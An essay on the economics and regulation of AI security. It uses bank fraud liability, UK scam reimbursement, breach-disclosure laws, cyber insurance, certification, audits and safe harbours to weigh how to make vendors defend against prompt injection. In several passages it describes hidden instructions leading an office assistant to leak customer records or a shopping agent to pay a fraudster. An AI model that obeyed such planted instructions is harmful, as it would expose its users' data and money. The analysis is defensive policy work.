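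American banks suffered much less fraud than British ones, and Anderson found that they also spent less on security. Most British banks had bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. But almost all the frauds came from mistakes in how banks had designed and run their systems. Anderson concluded that British banks had the hardware mainly to show that they had been careful. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) gives Hal Varian's explanation that British banks became careless because the law protected them from the losses.

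This comparison has weaknesses because it covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways, and because Anderson had advised people in disputes with banks. But the British banks' main argument against refunds, that they would lead to a large number of false claims, did not hold up. In the United States, such claims cost each bank only about $15,000 a year.

The rule about proof would matter at least as much for AI products. The insurance broker's customers are worse off than Judd, who had a statement listing each withdrawal and knew which bank was involved. Even if the broker or vendor had to prove it was not at fault, the rule would help only customers who had traced a fraud back to the theft.

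Vendors have more reason to find out whether their guardrails work if they have to pay for thefts than if they only need to look careful, which they can do by showing that they bought a guardrail.

### Refunds for scam victims

A recent British rule provides better data. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send them money, perhaps by pretending to be a builder or the victim's bank. Many banks had promised refunds under a voluntary code. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

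Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023. The value of scams was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and reporting, so the benefit exceeded the cost by £17 million to £29 million a year.

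The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The consultants therefore checked whether fraud had fallen most at the firms with the most to lose from the rule.

| Change in fraud as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest rates before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all |
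| Fraudulent payments sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

Some of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because firms that had an unusually bad 2023 were likely to do better afterwards. But the firms' own accounts support the consultants' reading. Firms that had not signed the voluntary code were more likely to describe major new investment. One had its chief executive lead a review of fraud controls and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

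Fraudsters also adapted. Losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase was fraud displaced by the rule, it would offset more than half of the £73 million.

The fall may not last either. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) cites figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, that put losses in the first half of 2026 at £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier. These figures include types of fraud the rule doesn't cover, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) notes. They also count scams when a bank closes the claim, which for an investment scam can be more than a year after the payment. So some of the increase comes from older scams, and the figures don't contradict Frontier Economics' result for the first year.

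UK Finance's Ruth Ray complained in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026) that "only the banking sector reimburses victims". The complaint is fair, even though banks would benefit from sharing the bill, because 58% of the cases in the first half of 2026 began online. The reimbursement rule gives a social network that carries a fraudster's advertisements no reason to remove them.

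The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of the reckless customers or market exits that some people had predicted. One reason customers did not become noticeably more careless may be that only 24% of consumers had heard of the reimbursement rule. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as fraud by the customer, although a few firms suspected that the true figure was higher.

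Since October 2023 the regulator has also published figures on how well the largest banking groups deal with these scams. Most firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals but did not name them as a main reason for investing, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. This is discouraging for public rankings of AI models, but a vendor can probably switch models more easily than a family can be persuaded to switch banks, and it has engineers who can understand the results.

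The charge on the receiving bank is the part of the rule most relevant to AI. That bank usually has no relationship with the victim, just as the model provider has none with the broker's customers, and before the rule it had little reason to close a fraudster's account. Splitting the loss is not a complete solution, though. If the broker and its vendor each had to pay half of the $8 million loss, and a dollar of protection from either was equally effective, the earlier formula implies that they would spend about $183,000 between them, less than the $300,000 that was best for everyone. A split works better when each side controls something that the other cannot.

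Stolen records are also harder to compensate than stolen money. A scam victim loses a known sum on a known date through a traceable payment, whereas a copied insurance file has no obvious price and a criminal may not use it for years. In AI, the closest match to such a scam is a hidden instruction that tricks a shopping agent into paying the wrong person with its user's money. A refund rule like the British one could cover that case with few changes.

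### Laws that make firms admit breaches

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their personal data. By 2018 every other American state had done the same. Lawmakers expected the warnings to let customers protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and expected firms to improve their security to avoid having to send them.

Data breach disclosure laws seemed to reduce identity theft at first. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints that victims made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the study could compare changes in states with a law to those in states without one yet. Identity theft caused by data breaches fell by 6.1% on average. The study could not tell how much of this came from customers taking more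 care and how much from firms doing so, so it is only indirect evidence of better security.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft in 2005–2010, but no significant change over the longer period of 2005–2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records lost either, even under the laws that let customers sue. The result for breaches is hard to interpret because the laws make firms reveal breaches that they would once have kept quiet, so the recorded number can stay level while the real number falls. This problem, which Romanosky and colleagues had given as a reason for not using breach counts, does not affect complaints of identity theft.

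The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before its law. Where firms also had to notify a state regulator, reports of identity theft fell by about 10%. Basic disclosure to customers and a right to sue had small effects. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%, possibly because people who receive many warnings about low-risk breaches stop reading them.

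*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured security directly by tracking which version of web server software 213,810 companies were running. Old versions have known flaws, and the companies using them suffered more breaches. After California's disclosure law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, or about ten days newer on average and about a month newer for the most popular websites. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, because the comparison group included companies outside California that also had to obey the law if they had Californian customers.

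Firms may have responded so weakly because they rarely lose many customers after a breach. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. It compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with the 114 farther away, because angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no decline in sales or visits.

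That result is less decisive than the title suggests, because the margin of error was about 18% either way on sales and about 6% on visits, so the study could have missed a modest loss of customers. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer, in which customers whose data had leaked spent less through the affected channel, such as its website or its shops. But they moved some of their spending to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded.

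Disclosure laws already apply to AI products when an assistant leaks personal records, but usually not when a hijacked assistant gives biased advice or deletes files. They also depend on the firm noticing the leak, so a firm that looks for leaks can face penalties it would otherwise have avoided. The law article *Data Insecurity Laws* argues that better security can increase the penalties that companies running online services should expect, because most penalties follow the discovery of a breach.

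Suppose the broker keeps no logs, has a 20% chance of a theft each year and would notice one theft in four, so its chance of having to report a theft is 5%. It then buys logging, which cuts the chance of a theft to 15% by letting staff stop some attacks early, but it now notices nine thefts in ten. Its chance of having to report one rises to 13.5%, so its expected legal costs more than double even though its customers are safer. A law could correct this by setting much lower penalties for breaches that firms find and report themselves, or by fining firms that keep no logs whether or not they suffer a breach.

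### Can insurers reward good security?

An insurer could show managers the cost of weak security every year. To cover the broker's own $2 million loss, it would have to charge at least $400,000 a year at a 20% risk of theft and $200,000 at a 10% risk. The $100,000 of protection that halves the risk would then cut the next bill by $200,000. An insurer also sees claims from many firms, so it could learn which protections work, which no single broker can do.

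Insurance gives a broker a reason to improve its security only if the insurer checks that security and sets the premium accordingly. If every broker is charged the same premium, an insured broker has less reason to spend on security than an uninsured one, because the insurer pays for the theft. A policy that covers only the broker's losses also leaves out the customers' $6 million, unless the law makes the broker responsible for it.

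Insurance has been a weak influence on ordinary cyber security. In 2002 optimists predicted that insurers would soon sell billions of dollars of cover a year, but by 2005 researchers were asking why this had not happened. According to Anderson, the explanations they discussed were that one attack could hit many customers at once, that liability was hard to assign, and that the risk might have been exaggerated. Anderson adds that breach notification laws helped the market to grow, because writing to 5 million customers is a large and definite bill that a firm will pay to insure. These laws may therefore have made pressure from insurers possible, even though they had little direct effect on security.

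The cyber insurance market grew, but in 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers had more influence after ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, became expensive for them around 2020. Many then began to require multi-factor authentication before they would sell a policy. Insurers can verify this control easily because a firm either has it or does not, and they could check for an approval rule on AI agents in the same way.

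AI also worsens the problem of simultaneous losses, because so many products use models from the same few companies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 brokers, each with a 10% chance a year of a $2 million theft. If the thefts are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120, and can plan to pay roughly $200 million. But if all the brokers use assistants built on the same model, and the thefts happen when somebody finds a flaw in it, the insurer might pay nothing for nine years and $2 billion in the tenth. Few insurers would want to cover the second group, even though the average annual cost is the same.

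Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes all cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Such policies often exclude data breaches already, so the new wording would make little difference to the broker, whose loss would fall under a cyber policy. It matters more to the maker of a home assistant that could turn off the heating.

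An insurance exclusion creates some pressure, because a firm that cannot insure a loss has to bear it. But it applies equally to careful and careless vendors, and it leaves victims worse off if the firm cannot pay.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance linked to it. To get a certificate, a vendor must let outside specialists attack its agent, including with prompt injection. To keep the certificate, it must have the tests repeated at least every quarter. These requirements are stricter than those of the usual compliance audits, and repeating the tests partly addresses the problem of them going out of date.

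An insurer that certifies a weak agent will have to pay claims, so it has more reason than an ordinary auditor to be strict. But a new insurer also needs customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and it will not learn for some years whether certified agents suffer fewer thefts. Vendors who already have good defences are the most likely to apply, so a low number of claims would not by itself show that certification had improved anyone's security.

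### What the standards ask for, and who checks

The UK's AI code of practice has 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 builds on the code, and DSIT plans to update the code to match. Both say developers must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and test them before release.

No developer can fully meet a requirement to withstand attacks, and neither document sets a numerical threshold for compliance. A vendor could therefore comply by running 50 old jailbreaks against its assistant and seeing them all fail, or by paying a team to spend a month adapting attacks to it.

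| Document | What it requires on hostile inputs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI code of practice | Design to withstand attacks, and testing before release | Nobody, since the code is voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Much the same | Nobody, unless a customer or contract demands it |
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Nothing specific to AI | A certification body reviews the firm's answers, and the higher level adds a technical test |
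| AIUC-1 | Regular attacks by outside testers | An auditor that the vendor pays |

In DSIT's survey, 92% of AI security suppliers had heard of the code, 86% had heard of the ETSI standard, and half referred to such documents when they created or sold services. The documents are useful to these suppliers because they list protections that customers ought to buy. The survey did not measure whether companies that build AI products follow either document.

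Governments could give the standards more force by refusing to buy products that fall short. They are large customers, and a vendor that strengthens a product for a government will often sell the same product to private companies. Britain's central government already sets a similar condition for ordinary security. Since 2014, it has required suppliers on many contracts involving personal data to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate or show equivalent protection. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates, but a vendor could meet all five requirements and still sell an assistant that obeys hidden instructions.

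A White House memorandum of April 2025 on buying AI told federal agencies to use contracts to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and monitor how well a product performs. It does not set a minimum level of resistance to attack, so an agency that wants one has to write it into the contract.

Critics of purchasing rules usually object that they reward paperwork. A large vendor can employ people to fill in forms, while a small one with a safer product may not bother to bid. Anderson's experience with banks suggests another danger, that managers buy just enough security to avoid blame. A buyer could reduce both problems by asking for a demonstration instead of a document. For example, a ministry could have its own specialists email hidden instructions to each competing assistant and publish how many attempts each one withstood. The ministry would pay for the test, at almost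 no cost to a small vendor.

### Letting private regulators compete

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious way to check. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that governments are too slow and too short of money to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They propose splitting the work:

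- The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
- Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop ways of achieving that result and compete to sell their services.
- Each AI company has to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
- The government supervises the private regulators.

Their worked example is adversarial attacks on the AI models in commercial drones. The same scheme could cover office assistants. A government might require that an attacker with a fixed budget succeed in no more than five out of 100 test scenarios. One private regulator might meet that limit by restricting what its clients' agents can do, and another by attacking its clients' products every week and making them fix the weaknesses it found. If attackers found a new method, a regulator could change its rules in days, while a parliament might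 take years.

The main objection is that the companies choose and pay their own regulators, and will prefer a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield discuss this risk at length and give two examples of private oversight going wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky investments whose sellers were paying them. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed. Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about private certification of medical devices and about the approved regulators of legal services in the UK.

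Their answer is that the government must be willing to punish a private regulator whose clients miss the target. This requires the government to measure the result independently, which is the hardest part when the target concerns attacks. Successful prompt injections, unlike aircraft accidents, are not public or easy to count, so the government would have to run its own attacks on a random sample of products. A government that could do this well would have solved much of the problem that the private regulators were supposed to solve, although it would need far fewer staff than if it regulated every company directly.

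### Independent audits

A simpler proposal is to make AI companies pay an outside auditor to examine their security every year, including internal records that customers cannot see.

The conflict of interest is the same as for private regulators, and security testing has suffered from it before. Anderson notes that under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the party that was going to rely on a product evaluated it. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate the product, and a laboratory that fails too many products can expect vendors to go elsewhere.

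An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories were assigned an auditor instead of choosing one, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors in this group became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

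A regulator could copy all three changes for AI security. Repeat measurements would be harder than at a smokestack, because a vendor can block the exact attacks used in the last audit. The second team would need to write new attacks with the same time and information as the first. If it succeeded far more often, either the first team had been lenient or the product had become weaker, and the regulator would need to find out which.

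A vendor can pass even an honest audit with an insecure product if the auditor checks only procedures. An auditor can confirm that the broker's vendor has a policy on prompt injection, trains its staff and keeps a register of risks, without sending the assistant a hostile email. Such an audit costs less and causes fewer arguments, so companies and auditors will tend to prefer it. To prevent this, a law would have to require auditors to attack the product.

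### Safe harbours

A safe harbour offers a company legal protection in return for meeting a standard. Ohio passed one for data security in 2018. A company that follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, has a defence if victims of a data breach sue it for failing to take reasonable care, so it knows in advance what it has to do.

Firms do respond to legal incentives for security. Many breach notification laws excuse a company from warning customers if the stolen data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker found in 2011, according to Murciano-Goroff, that hospitals encrypted more in states whose laws had this exemption. Most firms responded less clearly to the notification duty itself, probably because the exemption required only one specific purchase, encryption.

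Miller and Tucker found no evidence that hospitals which adopted encryption lost less data overall, and speculated that some had become careless about other controls. A list of controls can also miss a new threat. The broker could encrypt its whole customer database and still lose it to a hidden instruction, because the assistant has permission to read the records.

A safe harbour for AI written in 2024 might well have required a guardrail, and a year later Nasr and colleagues broke most of the guardrails they tested. A company that had bought one would have kept its legal protection and had little reason to replace the guardrail. The protection could expire after a year or two unless the company met an updated list of requirements, although companies that already complied would argue with those that did not over every update.

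If meeting the list removes all liability, a vendor has no reason to do anything that is not on it. Lam (2015) studied a model in which both the vendor and its customers can reduce the damage from attacks. In the model, a vendor that was liable for all the damage spent too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. A minimum standard combined with partial liability did better. In the broker's case, the standard could require approval before an agent sends records to an unknown address, and a vendor that complied could still owe a fixed share of any loss. The remaining liability would give the vendor a reason to look for other weaknesses before attackers find them.
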